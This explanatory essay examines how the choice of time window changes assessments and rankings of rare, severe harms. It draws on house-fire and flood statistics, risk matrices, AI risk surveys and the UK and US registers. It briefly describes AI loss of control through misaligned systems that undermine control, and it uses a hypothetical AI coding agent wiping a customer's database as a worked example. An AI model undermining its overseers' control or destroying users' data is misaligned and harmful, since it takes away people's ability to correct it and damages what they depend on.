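# How the choice of time horizon distorts assessments of rare but severe AI harms

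## What a time horizon does in a risk assessment

A risk assessment is a structured judgement about what harm could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Engineers write them for dams, insurers for storms, governments for pandemics, and AI companies now write them for their own models. Each one covers some period, called its time horizon or window, because a harm that is very unlikely tomorrow may be quite likely this century.

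Some definitions of risk specify a time period. The definition of disaster risk adopted by the United Nations General Assembly, given in *Disaster risk* (2017) by UNDRR, the UN's office for disaster risk reduction, covers the potential loss of life, injury or damage "in a specific period of time". Others don't, such as that of the US standards institute NIST, which defines risk as a composite of an event's likelihood and the magnitude of its consequences. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for estimating an AI system's risk continually while it runs, starts from NIST's wording but counts harm "over a specified time horizon". This addition is right because a likelihood has no definite value without a period.

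### A house fire over one year and over thirty

*Home Structure Fires* (2019), from the US National Fire Protection Association, gives a rate of 1.1 reported home fires per thousand people in 2017. For households of 2.5 people, that comes to 2.75 fires per thousand households, or about a 1 in 360 chance each year. This is a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time (usually a year) that a given harmful event happens if it has not happened yet.

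Over the next thirty years, the same household has about an 8% chance of a fire if the annual rate stays constant. The chance of getting through one year without a fire is 0.99725, so the chance of getting through thirty is about 92%. The insurer BHHC, in *Useful statistics about fires in the home and their costs to homeowners*, puts the chance of a fire over an average lifetime at 1 in 4. Reaching that figure with the same calculation requires an annual rate about a third higher than the 2017 rate, lasting nearly eighty years.

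Rates can change over time. In 1980 the US figure was 3.2 fires per thousand people, almost three times as high. A homeowner who projected that rate over the next thirty years would have estimated about a 21% chance of a fire, which was too high because the rate was falling. A one-year estimate from the same rate would have been roughly right.

Severity is the size of the loss if the event happens, measured in deaths, money or some other stated unit. ConsumerAffairs' *How many house fires occur each year?* (2026) cites NFPA averages for 2016 to 2020 of 350,800 home fires, 2,708 deaths and $7.3 billion of direct property damage a year. The average fire therefore caused about $20,800 of damage and 0.008 deaths. These averages combine fires that only scorch a kitchen with fires that destroy a house.

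Expected loss is the probability of each possible outcome in the window multiplied by its severity, then summed. For our household, it is about $57 over one year and, if we count only the first fire, about $1,650 over thirty years. Expected loss is an average, not the amount a household would lose in a fire. It is useful for comparing one risk with another, or with the price of a smoke alarm.

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could occur. Cooking equipment causes 49% of American home fires, so the natural measure of a kitchen's exposure is the number of times somebody turns on the stove. A family that cooks twice as often has, other things equal, about twice the chance of a cooking fire in the same year. For an AI system, the occasions might be queries answered or agents running. People who work on natural hazards use "exposure" and "hazard" a little differently. In PreventionWeb's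 *Understanding disaster risk*, exposure means the people, housing and other assets in a hazard-prone area, and a hazard is the flood or earthquake itself, not the rate at which it occurs.

### Likelihood-impact matrices

Most official assessments use a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, rather than computing expected losses. In the UK government's *Health security risk assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), officials first write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard, the worst version they find plausible after excluding extreme ones. They then judge how likely that scenario is within the assessment's five-year window and, separately, how it would affect health, health care, the economy and society. They score each judgement from 1 to 5, and the two scores determine the risk's cell in the grid.

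The National Risk Register, Britain's public list of the emergencies it plans for, works the same way. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the chance of a scenario "occurring at least once in the assessment timescale". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) gives a chance below 0.2% a score of 1, 0.2–1% a 2, 1–5% a 3, 5–25% a 4, and above 25% a 5. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and international order.

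Put the house fire through those bands and the effect of the window is easy to see.

| Window | Chance of at least one fire | Likelihood score on the UK scale | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 0.3% | 2 | about $57 |
| 5 years | about 1.4% | 3 | about $280 |
| 30 years | about 8% | 4 | about $1,650 |

The house, the stove and the family are the same in all three rows. Each boundary on the UK scale is five times the one below it, so making the window five times as long raises a rare risk by about one band. The top band is open-ended, so a risk that already scores 5 stays there as the window lengthens, while rarer risks move up towards it. A long enough window would put nearly every risk in the top band.

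In practice, I think the time horizon probably affects the impact score as well as the likelihood score, even though the impact score doesn't include a time period. Officials discard "highly unlikely extremes" before they score anything, and what looks like an extreme over five years may look like a fair possibility over a hundred.

The grid also leaves out some risks. The UK guide uses it only for acute risks, meaning discrete events that call for an emergency response. It puts risks that develop slowly, such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence", in a separate analysis with its own method.

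Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. It can put very different risks in the same cell and rank a smaller risk above a larger one. These errors are worst when the less frequent hazards are the more severe ones, as with rare but severe AI harms. Cox found that using a matrix in such cases can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

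Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating. Because an ounce of fuel counts as negligible, the small leak is rated a medium risk and the big one a high risk, even though the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. The frequency scale puts one spill a week and 840 in the same category, "very often". Asking whether a harm will happen "at least once" within a time window creates the same problem if the harm can repeat, because the answer is the same for one occurrence as for many.

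### Ranking by expected loss

Krisper's advice is to drop matrices and work with quantities. The simplest way is to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and a loss, multiply, add up, and rank the risks by their totals. Banerjee and Raju write this as

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

where ω is an outcome, L(ω) the harm it does and p(ω) its probability. The formula has no symbol for time. The window sits inside p(ω), which is the probability of the outcome *within the horizon*, and anyone who copies the formula without the sentence above it loses the window without noticing. The list of outcomes can depend on it too, because some outcomes need longer than a year to unfold.

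*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses expected harm to assess AI misuse. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it breaks the risk into representative scenarios and separates the harm expected without AI from the harm that AI adds. It then links signs of an AI model's ability, such as benchmark scores, to the numbers in the risk model. Separating the two harms matters for the choice of time horizon because they may grow at different rates.

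Surveys of experts can fall between a matrix and a full calculation. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked its panel how likely each of five levels of harm was from a given AI risk "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)", and each expert spread 100 points across the levels. This records more than a single matrix cell, because it can show both a large chance of minor harm and a small chance of catastrophe from the same risk. The time window affects the whole spread. An expert answering for thirty years instead of five might move points from "minor" to "catastrophic" as well as away from "negligible".

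### The AI harms at issue

The harm that most divides experts is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The usual worry is about misaligned systems, which tend to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of their developers, their users or society at large. For such a system to cause loss of control, it must be capable of undermining control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed with the necessary access and opportunity. The hazard rate therefore depends on all three conditions, and each can change independently of the others.

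Catastrophic misuse occurs when a person or group uses a capable AI system to do great harm, for example with a pathogen or an attack on infrastructure, and it does not require misalignment. Another risk is the failure of systems that many people depend on. The UK added "digital resilience failure" to its risk register after the global IT outage of July 2024, which was an ordinary software failure. AI systems inside power grids, banks or cloud platforms could fail everywhere at once in much the same way.

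How bad such an event must be to count as catastrophic varies enormously:

- California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on advanced AI, draw the line at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts for which MIT FutureTech published the question above, puts it at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion.
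- *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples.

The legal threshold and the experts' threshold differ by a factor of 20,000 in lives lost. Events that meet the lower threshold must be at least as frequent as those that meet the higher one, so a "chance of catastrophe within five years" means little until the reader knows which threshold the assessor used.

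A fire insurer can estimate risk by counting past fires. *Home Structure Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) reports an average of 354,400 American home fires a year for 2013–2017. For AI, there are no events to count at the million-death thresholds, and a few years without one are almost as consistent with a yearly chance of several per cent as with one in a million. The notes to the expert study therefore describe its probabilities as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

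The possible losses are also hard to bound. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite consider human extinction a plausible result of losing control of AI, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The systems being assessed also keep changing, whereas the American fire rate took 37 years to fall by two thirds. Bengio and colleagues, on evidence up to December 2025, judged that the AI systems of the day lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but did not claim that this would still hold several years later. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence risks serious harm in the meantime.

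### Windows, timelines and METR's "time horizon"

In writing about AI risk, "time horizon" can also mean the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete, which is unrelated to the period a risk assessment covers. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, uses the phrase this way. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff first establish how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks, fit a curve for its chance of success against the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. An agent whose curve crosses 50% at two hours has a 50% time horizon of two hours.

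METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Bengio and colleagues write of "the time horizons on which agents can autonomously operate", but METR expressly rejects that reading on its page. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours of human work and none above 30 hours, whereas the windows of risk assessments run to years. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

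"Timelines", by contrast, are forecasts of when advanced AI, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), will arrive. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The terms are easy to confuse because forecasters base timelines partly on METR's numbers. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses tenfold yearly growth in METR's measure, up from about threefold before 2024, to argue for a median of three years until AGI. The online essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* notes that the widely read AI 2027 forecast drew on the same measure.

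Timelines do matter indirectly, because they affect which systems a window covers. If an assessor accepts that three-year median, a one-year window covers mostly systems like those already in use, while a five-year window probably includes some far more capable ones, whose hazard rates nobody has yet been able to observe. An assessor who expects AGI in forty years can treat the two windows as much more alike.

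### Rescaling or reordering

The choice of time window makes little difference to a household with only one risk to consider. It begins to matter when several risks compete for the same money and attention. One way to compare two risks, A and B, is to divide A's expected loss over T years by B's. If the ratio is the same for every T, changing the window rescales both losses equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the ratio is below 1 for short windows and above 1 for long ones, B ranks higher over short windows and A over long ones, so whoever chooses the window also determines the ranking, perhaps without meaning to.

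Whether a time horizon merely rescales all risks or reorders them matters in practice for AI harms, for two reasons. First, their hazard rates may change quickly, and at a different pace from those of floods or pandemics. Second, most of their losses may come from a few enormous events, which a short record will usually miss and an assessor may therefore leave out of the total.

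## The windows now in use, and where AI ranks under each

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* provides the clearest example of AI's rank changing as the window lengthens. The Forum asked people in business, government, universities and civil society to rate 33 global risks. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk.

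Most other assessments that cover AI use a single window or none. Comparing one window with another therefore means comparing assessments that also asked different questions of different people.

### Two years and ten years in the Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum collected answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and kept 1,302 of them. Respondents scored each risk from 1 to 7 for its "likely impact (severity)", once over two years and once over ten. The Forum then ranked the risks by their average scores. Other risks besides AI also moved a long way in the rankings.

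| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 33 | 25 |

Respondents gave no probabilities, and "likely impact" could mean either how bad an AI disaster would be or how much harm to expect from it. Someone who thinks a disaster would be terrible but is very unlikely might rate it 7 on the first reading or 2 on the second. The averages probably blend likelihood with severity, and nobody can now separate the two. The climb from 30th to 5th could mean that respondents expect AI disasters to become more probable, or worse, or both.

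Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. Biodiversity loss's score worsened the most between the two periods, yet it climbed 24 places while AI climbed 25. Where scores are close together, a small rise in a risk's average score can move it past many others. But the rise in AI's score was among the largest, so closely spaced scores can't fully explain its climb.

The World Economic Forum suggests two reasons for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may see its harms as fairly distant, or they may count them under more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. Only the first reason is about time. AI contributes to both misinformation, which ranked 2nd over two years, and cyber insecurity, which ranked 6th. If respondents count the AI harms of 2027 as "misinformation" and those of 2035 as "AI", part of the jump in AI's rank comes from the change of label.

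The Forum also published a ranking for 2026 alone, in which AI came 8th, compared with 30th over two years. The two rankings were based on different questions. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a material global crisis that year, and the Forum counted the votes. About 4% chose AI, or roughly fifty people. A minority of that size can lift a risk well up a vote count while hardly moving an average. The sequence 8th, 30th, 5th therefore doesn't show worry about AI falling and then rising again.

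### Five years in the expert panel

In September 2025, while the Forum was still collecting answers, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland began surveying AI specialists for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds were finished by November, and 214 of the 272 panel members completed all of them.

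The researchers chose a five-year window, ending in September 2030, as a compromise. They wanted it short enough for experts to draw on visible trends and long enough to include a plausible jump in what AI can do or how people use it.

The main scenario in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assumes that governments and companies carry on as they are, with no new AI-specific safeguards. In that scenario, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyber-offence or weapons development. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%. The estimate for misalignment was about 17%, and fell to 9% in a second scenario where governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. The panel still gave every risk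 at least a 5% chance in the second scenario.

A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe, but so would intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that an expert might have had only one of them in mind. False or misleading information got 12.8%, but the experts who rated it probably weren't mostly picturing a million deaths. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities isn't the probability of a million deaths either.

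A reader also cannot combine the eighteen figures into one. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe by 2030 about 85% likely. The researchers warn against reading the results this way because they never asked for the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons.

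The panel's estimates may also be too high. Its members are specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a track record, some put themselves forward, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The researchers cite earlier work in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. As section 1 noted, they present the figures as summaries of belief. The figures still show that a sizeable group of informed people did not regard AI catastrophe as remote, even within five years.

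### Why the two surveys disagree

The Forum's and the panel's surveys took place around the same time but differ in nearly every other way, so comparing the Forum's 30th place with the panel's 21.5% does not show how much difference three more years make.

| | World Economic Forum | Delphi panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | August–September 2025 | September–November 2025 |
| Respondents | 1,302 people from many fields | 272 AI risk specialists |
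| Place of AI on the list | one of 33 global risks | all 24 risks |
| Question | severity score from 1 to 7 | 100 points spread over five levels of harm |
| Periods | two years and ten years | five years |

The length of the window can explain little of the gap, most of which must come from who answered and what they were asked to judge. As a rough calculation, if the yearly chance stayed constant, 21.5% over five years would be about 9% over two. Someone who believed in a 9% chance of catastrophe by late 2027 would be unlikely to rank AI below inflation, which the Forum's respondents put 21st. If the yearly chance rose over time, the two-year figure would be lower, but the rise would have to be very steep to put AI near the bottom of the list.

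*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives a range of 0.01% to 0.35% from forecasting tournaments for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's highest estimate is about sixty times the upper end of that range. Part of the difference arises because the tournament's definition of a catastrophe required 800 million deaths, while the panel's required one million. Another part presumably arises because different people made the estimates. The length of the window can explain very little of the difference, since both windows close in 2030.

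Even within one panel, a risk's rank depends on the question asked. When all the experts named the three risks that most concerned them over the same five years, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th, but it ranked 20th when specialists in that field rated its severity. Isolating the effect of the window requires comparing answers from the same people to the same question. The Forum's two-year and ten-year ranks allow that comparison but don't include probabilities, which the panel gave for only one window.

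### Britain's two windows, and AI outside both

The UK Government's ranking, the *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials assess accidents, natural hazards and other non-malicious risks over five years, but malicious ones, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, over two, because the government says those threats "can change much more quickly".

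These periods are quite new. Until 2019 the government looked five years ahead. It then cut the window to two years and removed much of the longer-term thinking, according to *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, a submission to a parliamentary inquiry by Hilton, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The next overhaul, finished in 2022, restored the five-year window for non-malicious risks. The UK Government's *About the National Risk Register* says this is because officials can assess these risks "with confidence over a longer timeframe". The window for a flood therefore went from five years to two and back to five within three years, and its likelihood score could have changed each time even if the yearly chance of a flood had not.

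Hilton objected that a two-year window left out risks, such as those from new technologies, that were unlikely to happen soon but more likely later. Disinformation had been growing for years, but it entered the register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G equipment. Going back to five years partly answers this objection, but it doesn't help with AI, because in the same overhaul officials removed all "chronic" risks from the register, and they now count AI among these.

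The register plots risks from both of its time windows on a single grid, and the Cabinet Office treats their scores as directly comparable. But a threat with the same yearly chance as a flood will be rated less likely, because officials assess it over only two years.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, assesses AI separately as one of 26 long-term problems. Officials dropped scoring for this document because they considered chronic risks too systemic and enduring for the usual probabilistic methods to work well. They instead used literature reviews, workshops about possible futures, and maps of how one risk might affect another. The four pages on AI contain no likelihood, impact score or stated period. They mention AI-enabled disinformation and easier access to AI for unsophisticated criminals under "short-term trajectories", and job losses and an AI arms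 race under "longer-term uncertainties", but don't specify how many years separate the two.

This is hard to reconcile with the government's reason for its two-year window. If malicious threats need a short window because they change quickly, AI presumably does too. According to the same four pages, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, a rate that would increase it at least 64-fold in two years. Officials plan to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could be years away.

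Although AI is classed as a chronic risk, it still affects the register's scores for acute risks. Officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, make that risk more likely or more serious. The UK Government links AI to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and notes that somebody might use frontier AI to design a biological weapon. AI misuse is therefore assessed over a two-year window, but only as an unstated part of another risk's score. Nobody outside government can tell how much of the score for a biological attack comes from AI, or how that share has changed.

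Loss of control is different because it need not involve a malicious person, and no existing entry obviously contains it. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister replied that they were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He gave no score or time period for them. The new edition of the national register, published five months later, still listed AI as a chronic risk.

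The expert panel's figures suggest how AI would rank if officials assessed it by the ordinary method. A 21.5% chance over five years falls in the register's second-highest likelihood band, which runs from 5% to 25%. A million deaths would far exceed the threshold for the highest impact score, which was just over 1,000 deaths when Hilton described it. AI with dangerous capabilities would therefore land in the same cell as "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, which the UK government lists first among its most significant risks.

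Nearly everything else on the panel's list would fall in the same band. Even with cost-effective precautions, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is enough to qualify. The comparison has obvious weaknesses, since the panel considered harm to the whole world while the register covers harm to the United Kingdom, and officials might well reject the panel's probabilities. But it shows that AI is absent from the top corner of the British grid because of a decision about categories, not because officials worked out a probability and found it small.

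### Thirty years and a century

American law sets a much longer time horizon. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on threats that could set back human civilisation worldwide. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next thirty years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. The department must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and repeat the exercise every decade.

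Asking for both periods is sensible because a thirty-year total doesn't show whether a danger is spread evenly or concentrated at the end, and the ten-year forecast provides some of that information. The research organisation RAND published the assessment in 2024. It covered six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably increase further in the coming decade. This conclusion gives a direction of change over ten years, which is easier to defend than a thirty-year probability but harder to compare with the cost of a precaution.

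The ten-year gap between reports suits volcanic risk better than AI risk. An assessment of AI made in 2024 would have to serve until the mid-2030s, and over thirty years most of the relevant systems would be ones that nobody had designed by 2024.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That is more than eight times the highest tournament figure for a catastrophe by 2030, even though extinction is a far higher threshold than 800 million deaths. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures may come from different groups of forecasters. But if both are close to what the participants believed, they expected nearly all of the danger to come after 2030. A five-year assessment that used their numbers would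 report a very small risk and leave out most of the danger they expected.

### What developers and AI laws ask for

Companies that build advanced AI also assess catastrophic risk, but their rules generally set no time window. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's staff test whether a model is capable enough that it could lead to harm on that scale, and determine what safeguards it would then need. They don't have to estimate how likely the harm is within a set period, such as one year or five years.

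The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked similarly. Anthropic committed to a full new assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had assessed. One sign of this was a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which accounts for better training methods as well as more hardware. Another was six months' worth of improvements to a model after its initial training. This six-month period is a review interval, meaning the time between one risk assessment and the next, and it doesn't specify how far ahead each assessment should look.

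California's SB 53 also sets no time window for catastrophic risk. It defines the term by the size of the harm and requires that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The law does set a schedule for review and reporting. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months.

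The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to being forward-looking. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, again without a stated period. They also agree to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. The estimate covers only when a capability will arrive, and the harm might follow within weeks, years later, or never.

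Where a document gives no period, the window in practice is the time until the next model. The developer assesses a particular model to decide whether to release it, then starts again when a more capable one is ready. For a company that releases models often, the window may be only a few months. This is partly reasonable, because a developer can't yet test the model it will build in three years. Tying assessments to capability also means that a sudden advance triggers a new assessment without waiting for a scheduled date.

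The weakness is that the assessed model may still be in use long after its successor appears, especially if its developer has let anyone download it. Nobody has to add up the risks across assessments, either. If a company released ten models in succession, each correctly assessed as having a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%.

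## Return periods: what a constant yearly chance adds up to

Small yearly chances add up, just as the small risks of ten successive AI models do. Flood engineers calculate the total chance over many years from the return period, which is the average time between events of at least a given size when the hazard rate is constant. A flood with a 100-year return period has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any one year.

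As with the house fire in section 1, the chance of at least one such flood in N years is 100% minus the chance of none. If T is the return period in years, the chance of escaping a flood in one year is 1 − 1/T. If one year's luck has no bearing on the next, the chance of escaping N years in a row is 1 − 1/T multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one flood is:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N

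For the 100-year flood over five years, 0.99 multiplied by itself five times is 0.951, which leaves 4.9%. Other return periods and windows give these figures:

| Return period | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 19% | 41% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 100 years | 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 26% | 63% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
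| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The 63% surprises people who expect a 100-year flood once a century. A century averages one such flood, but it has about a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. In the US Geological Survey's explainer *100 year flood*, hydrologists object to the term because it suggests 99 safe years after each flood, when a flood last year doesn't make one this year any less likely.

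The misreading can also lead someone drawing up a five-year plan to dismiss a 100-year event as too distant to matter, when it has about a one in twenty chance of happening before the plan ends. The figure of 100 reflects a policy judgment. *100-Year flood* (Holmes and Dinicola, 2010) explains that the 1% yearly chance seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly.

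The formula assumes that the chance stays the same every year, which is only roughly true even for river floods. USGS points out that a new dam or a diverted channel changes the return period. AI hazards may change much faster (see section 5). Holding the chance constant is still useful because it isolates the effect of the time window's length.

### Why a longer window usually leaves the ranking alone

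If the yearly chance p is small and the window isn't too long, the chance of at least one event in N years is close to N × p. Over five years, a 0.1% yearly chance adds up to 0.499%, and a 0.01% yearly chance to 0.04999%. Both are almost exactly five times the yearly chance, so the first event is still about ten times as likely as the second.

If yearly chances are constant, the time horizon cannot change a ranking by likelihood alone, because a higher yearly chance gives a higher total chance over any number of years. The horizon can change a ranking by expected loss, but for rare events only if the expected losses are nearly equal to begin with. For example, a 1-in-100-year event is 100 times as likely as a 1-in-10,000-year event over one year, and 87 times as likely over thirty years. The two could swap places only if their expected losses over one year were within about 15% of each other.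 Nobody knows the probability or the severity of a catastrophic AI harm that precisely, so an assessor who found such a swap should regard the two risks as equal over both periods.

When yearly rates are constant, shortening an assessment to one year reduces the expected loss from a rare disaster and from every other harm by the same factor. A minister dividing a fixed budget between them would therefore divide it the same way as under a longer assessment, which limits the complaint that short windows hide rare disasters.

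### Common events, counted once

The approximation becomes inaccurate for events common enough that their cumulative probability approaches 100%. Suppose a company faces two risks. Each year, there is a 50% chance that an AI coding agent wipes a customer's database, which would cost the company $10 million. There is also a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack on its power supply, which would cost $300 million. For simplicity, each event can happen at most once a year.

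| Window | Wiped database, counted once | Power attack, counted once | Wiped database, every occurrence | Power attack, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $5.0m | $3.0m | $5m | $3m |
| 2 years | $7.5m | $6.0m | $10m | $6m |
| 5 years | $9.7m | $14.7m | $25m | $15m |
| 30 years | $10.0m | $78.1m | $150m | $90m |

If the company multiplies the chance of at least one occurrence by the size of the loss, the wiped database has the larger expected loss over two years, but the power attack has the larger one over five. The ranking reverses because this method ignores every wiped database after the first, which caps the database's expected loss at $10 million however long the window is. If the company counts every occurrence, the database's expected loss is larger in every row, by the same ratio of 5 to 3.

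Government assessments that score the chance of a scenario happening at least once give rare risks more weight relative to common ones as the time window lengthens. This shift is unjustified if the common risks can recur. Scoring the expected number of events instead would avoid it.

Counting once is correct for some harms. Human extinction can't happen twice, and neither, by most definitions, can a permanent loss of control over AI. If the chance of losing control were 5% a year, the chance over thirty years would be 79%, not 150%. Because such a harm can happen at most once, its probability can't exceed 100%, and a long window does narrow the gap between a likely terminal event and an unlikely one.

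Discounting can also change the order of risks, though less often than one might think. A discount rate makes a loss count for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, a death fifty years from now counts as about 0.23 of a death today. (Section 8 covers the arguments over whether to discount deaths.) If each risk's yearly rate is constant and every occurrence counts, fifty years of losses discounted at 3% add up to about 26 times one year's losses instead of 50 times. This factor is the same for every such risk, so discounting doesn't change their order.

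Discounting changes the comparison between risks when they differ in timing. Suppose we count only the first event of each kind at the same company over fifty years. The first wiped database nearly always comes early, so discounting at 3% reduces its expected loss only from $10 million to $9.4 million. The first power attack, if there is one, may come decades later, and its expected loss falls from $118 million to $65 million. Discounting would also reduce the relative weight of a harm that follows its cause by many years, even if every occurrence counted.

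### Two windows on one matrix

The British register uses five years for accidents and two for attacks, so two risks with the same yearly chance can get different scores. A 0.4% yearly chance becomes 0.8% over two years, which scores 2 on the likelihood scale, and 2.0% over five years, which scores 3.

How often this happens depends on the yearly chance. The register's bands convert to the following yearly chances. Below the range shown, both kinds of risk fall in the lowest band, and above it, both fall in the highest.

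| Yearly chance | Score if an accident (five years) | Score if an attack (two years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04–0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1–0.2% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2–0.5% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5–1.0% | 3 | 3 |
| 1.0–2.5% | 4 | 3 |
| 2.5–5.6% | 4 | 4 |
| 5.6–13.4% | 5 | 4 |

In four of the seven ranges, the attack scores one band lower than an equally likely accident. The Cabinet Office says that a risk scoring 3 is approximately five times as likely as one scoring 2. If a flood and a cyberattack each had a 0.4% yearly chance, a reader who applied that rule would conclude that the flood was about five times as likely as the cyberattack.

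The published method has no step that corrects for this by converting likelihoods to a common period. For a malicious risk, officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into a percentage. The Cabinet Office says that the common scale allows "like-for-like comparison". In the guide to the 2026 edition, the UK government likewise says that the approach lets businesses compare threats accurately, but it describes no such conversion. Officials may make some informal adjustment, though it would be odd not to mention it.

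An error of this size would be hard to see in the standard phrases that British intelligence analysts use for probability. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) sets the five bands beside those phrases, and the bottom three bands, which cover everything below 5%, all share the phrase "remote chance", so an analyst using it would describe 0.8% and 2.0% in the same words.

The mismatch dates from 2022, when officials lengthened the window for non-malicious risks only. The 2019 assessment used two years for both malicious and non-malicious risks, according to a Cabinet Office statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), so the window did not favour either kind. Before 2019, wider national security risks had a separate assessment that covered the next twenty years.

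If officials added loss of control over AI to the register as a non-malicious risk, they would assess it over five years, compared with two for an AI-assisted biological attack. If each had a 0.4% yearly chance, loss of control would score 3 and the attack 2, only because the attack involves intent to harm.

An assessor with a probability P for a window of N years can correct this by calculating the yearly chance as 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N), then applying the first formula with an agreed window. The 0.8% becomes 0.4% a year and then 2.0% over five years. This assumes that the attack rate will hold for five years, which the government doubts. But comparing the two original scores directly amounts to assuming that nobody attacks in years three to five.

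### Cut-offs for inclusion

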